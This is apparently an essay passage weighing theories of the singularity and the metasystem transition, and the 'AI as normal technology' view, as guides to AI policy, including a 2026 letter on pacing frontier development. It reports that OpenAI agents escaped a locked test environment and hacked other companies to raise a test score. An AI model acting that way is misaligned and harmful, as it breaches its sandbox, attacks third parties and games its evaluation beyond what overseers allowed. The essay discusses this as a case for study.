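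On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories are not asking for a change of pace now, although he would go somewhat further than they do.

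Companies may need a government's help to slow down because they face the problem named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 4 and leaves its rival with nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both. Imposing the penalty requires detecting racing, which is what the tools are for.

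Belief in an intelligence explosion makes this dilemma worse, because it raises the reward for racing alone. The same belief can therefore lead a company to speed up, but lead a government with power over every company to slow them all down. The choice depends on who is deciding and whether they think anyone could control the winning system.

So far, an accident has had a more obvious effect on decisions than any theory. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He later said AI companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

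### What a singularity leaves to choose

Vinge's account can guide some decisions despite its prediction horizon. If he is right only in the mild sense, that progress will become harder to foresee, we can still make some plans beyond the horizon. Even under the strong claim, that we can predict nothing beyond it, people choose what happens before it. Vinge thought that we could set the initial conditions and steer towards less hostile outcomes. He doubted that laws could prevent the singularity, because a ban would leave automation's large competitive advantages to somebody else. But he urged more research on combining human and machine intelligence.

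A horizon is also a reason to keep choices reversible. A government that can't foresee what its power stations will be worth in ten years might lease one to an AI company for three years rather than sell it. This is sensible advice, but it applies equally to other kinds of uncertainty, such as a coming election or war.

A law of accelerating change raises the opposite worry, that the future is so predictable that nobody can alter it. The philosopher Nordmann (2007) answers this well in *If and Then*. Moore's Law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, stayed roughly true for decades because computer companies planned to meet it. A trend that depends on people's plans can change if they plan differently, as population growth did when people chose to have smaller families.

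Even someone who can't change a trend can use it to plan. Kurzweil has said that he began studying technological trends to time his own inventions, since a product has to suit the computers that will exist when it is finished. Trends can guide an inventor in this way, but they help a government less, because cheaper computing can serve medicine or mass surveillance, and the trend is no reason to prefer either.

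### The ethics of integration

Turchin's theory includes an explicit ethics. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (October 1989), Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn write that each of us should act to preserve the species and the ecosystem and to maximise "the potential for continued integration and evolution". They predict a world society with a world government. Further in the future, they expect some people to connect their nervous systems directly and form "human super-beings", which would give individuals a kind of immortality. Joining must be voluntary, and they expect only a small part of humanity to do so. They think this part will eventually control the universe while everyone else lives on as "human plankton".

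Turchin and Joslyn argue mainly that integration is an evolutionary necessity, because whatever does not develop perishes. But they also point out that most living matter still consists of plankton and other simple organisms, which have not perished. Even if integration helped a species survive, people could reasonably value other things more. Turchin and Joslyn partly accept this, since they say individuals choose their own supreme goals.

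The Manifesto calls for integration but warns that suppressing freedom leads to a dead end, as under totalitarianism. This excludes the extremes but gives no way to weigh integration against freedom in the cases between them. For example, a law that linked every citizen's health, tax and school records under a single number would integrate society, but it would also make people easier to control.

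Turchin and Joslyn admit that their ideas about integrating people are "very abstract and vague", but say that long-range goals can hardly be anything else. Abstract principles can guide people, as those of a constitution do, but a constitution has courts to decide what it requires in a particular case, and Turchin and Joslyn's ideas have no equivalent.

Last's *Information-energy metasystem model* (2015) proposes a model to guide political decisions about how societies should organise control. He thinks the Internet and renewable energy could support the next metasystem transition, but that more information is not enough. In extracts on the P2P Foundation's page *Information-Energy Metasystem Model*, he notes that America's National Security Agency used its new capacity to spy on citizens. He would rather give citizens the means to watch and regulate their government.

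Last's most specific proposal is a global commons, which *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (Last, 2017) describes as networks that follow the logic of neither states nor markets. According to P2P Foundation's *Conceptual Components of Global Commons*, he proposes two kinds of network. Automated networks would provide services such as health care, farming and energy, with universal access, no private property and, where desirable, no human labour. In the other kind, people would exchange goods and services based on trust and reputation, without money.

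These proposals are concrete enough for a government to accept or reject, but they don't follow from the theory. In his paper on human metasystem transitions, Last asks whether future control will come from a body like the United Nations, closer cooperation between states, stronger local government, or something new based on AI and collective intelligence. He admits he has "more questions than answers". The theory gives no reason to prefer a commons to a powerful United Nations. It also doesn't support his wish for a more equal world, since he counts the old, unequal agricultural empires as metasystems too.

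His timing has not held up well either. In 2017 he thought robots and AI might disrupt work on a large scale by about 2020–2025, and that this would signal a new global level of control. But most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on employment.

Potapov doubts that we have much choice. In the article that Logan and Braga reprinted, he writes that we can hardly choose to stop universal evolution, and he finds it difficult to imagine every country prohibiting all the relevant technologies. Governments can speed up or slow down a technology, but he thinks its inherent properties matter more. For example, he expects human-level AI to arrive before anyone can copy a human brain into a computer, whatever people prefer, because AI needs much less computing power.

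This may be true of evolution as a whole, but governments make decisions about particular technologies, and there restraint sometimes works. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. The commercial and military rewards of AI are far greater, so restraint would be harder. But Potapov's concession about speed matters, since a few years' delay could be enough to finish testing a dangerous system.

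The most useful part of the metasystem account for an AI laboratory is probably the question of who controls the top level. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, for example, an investigator would want to know which control above them had failed, though an engineer who had never heard of Turchin would ask the same question.

### Speculation as a premise for action

Nordmann objects when people introduce a future technology with an "if", as a mere possibility, and follow it with a "then" that needs attention now, as though the possibility were certain. In his clearest example, it is reasonable to ask whether withholding immortality would be murder if we could provide it, but it is a trick to conclude that anyone who questions the research today is an accomplice to murder. It would be a similar trick to move from "if there is an intelligence explosion, the first country to start one may rule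 the world" to "our country must start one first".

He considers ethical concern a scarce resource, so time spent on incredible futures takes attention away from technologies that are already changing people's lives. He also distrusts the curves that make such futures look close. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Participants at a workshop suggested that at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. But many curves can be drawn through two points, and a straight line through these gives only about 22 letters a minute in 2020.

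That example has since turned out better for the forecasters than Nordmann expected. In 2023, teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that turned patients' attempts to speak into 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of normal speech. The workshop's date was too early, but its idea was credible.

A common reply to Nordmann is that an unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for if it is bad enough. Suppose that spending £10 million would cut the chance of a £1 trillion disaster by a tenth. If the chance is one in a thousand, the spending saves £100 million on average. If the chance is one in a million, the spending saves only £100,000 on average and is a waste of money. The reply is correct in principle, but a government cannot afford to prepare for every disaster that would be bad enough. It also needs a rough estimate of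 how likely each one is, which it cannot work out from the size of the disaster.

Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for arguing that human-level AI by 2050 was important to consider because nobody could rule it out. His complaint about the lack of evidence was fair in 2007, but it is much less fair now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research work.

Nordmann gave the response to global warming as an example of a better approach. People first checked that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow or stop it, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. Researchers can now study AI's effect on AI research in the same way. They can't yet do this for super-beings with connected nervous systems, so his objection still applies to much of the Cybernetic Manifesto.

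### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a rival basis for policy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the Internet, and expect its effects on the economy to take decades because companies have to turn an invention into products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Electricity brought factories large gains only after their owners redesigned them around electric motors.

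Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and on reducing uncertainty about what AI is doing. Their proposals include reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they say concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

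This guidance is much clearer than any the singularity or the metasystem transition provides. It favours open access and stronger defences over tight restrictions, and governments can start at once because most of the measures are useful anyway. Its weakness is that a government following it would need to know when to stop treating AI as normal.

Slow adoption also offers only partial protection. Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked, did not have to adopt those agents to be breached. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they recommend better cyber defences, but defences take time to build, and attackers may improve faster.

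The views partly overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties to keep access to advanced AI, and hospitals and factories could change slowly even while AI companies progress very fast. The sharpest disagreement is over enforced pauses. A government that doesn't know who is right could still develop ways to verify a pause without imposing one, as "Pacing the Frontier" asks. It could also decide in advance what would trigger a pause, such as AI research that kept speeding up on a fixed supply of chips.
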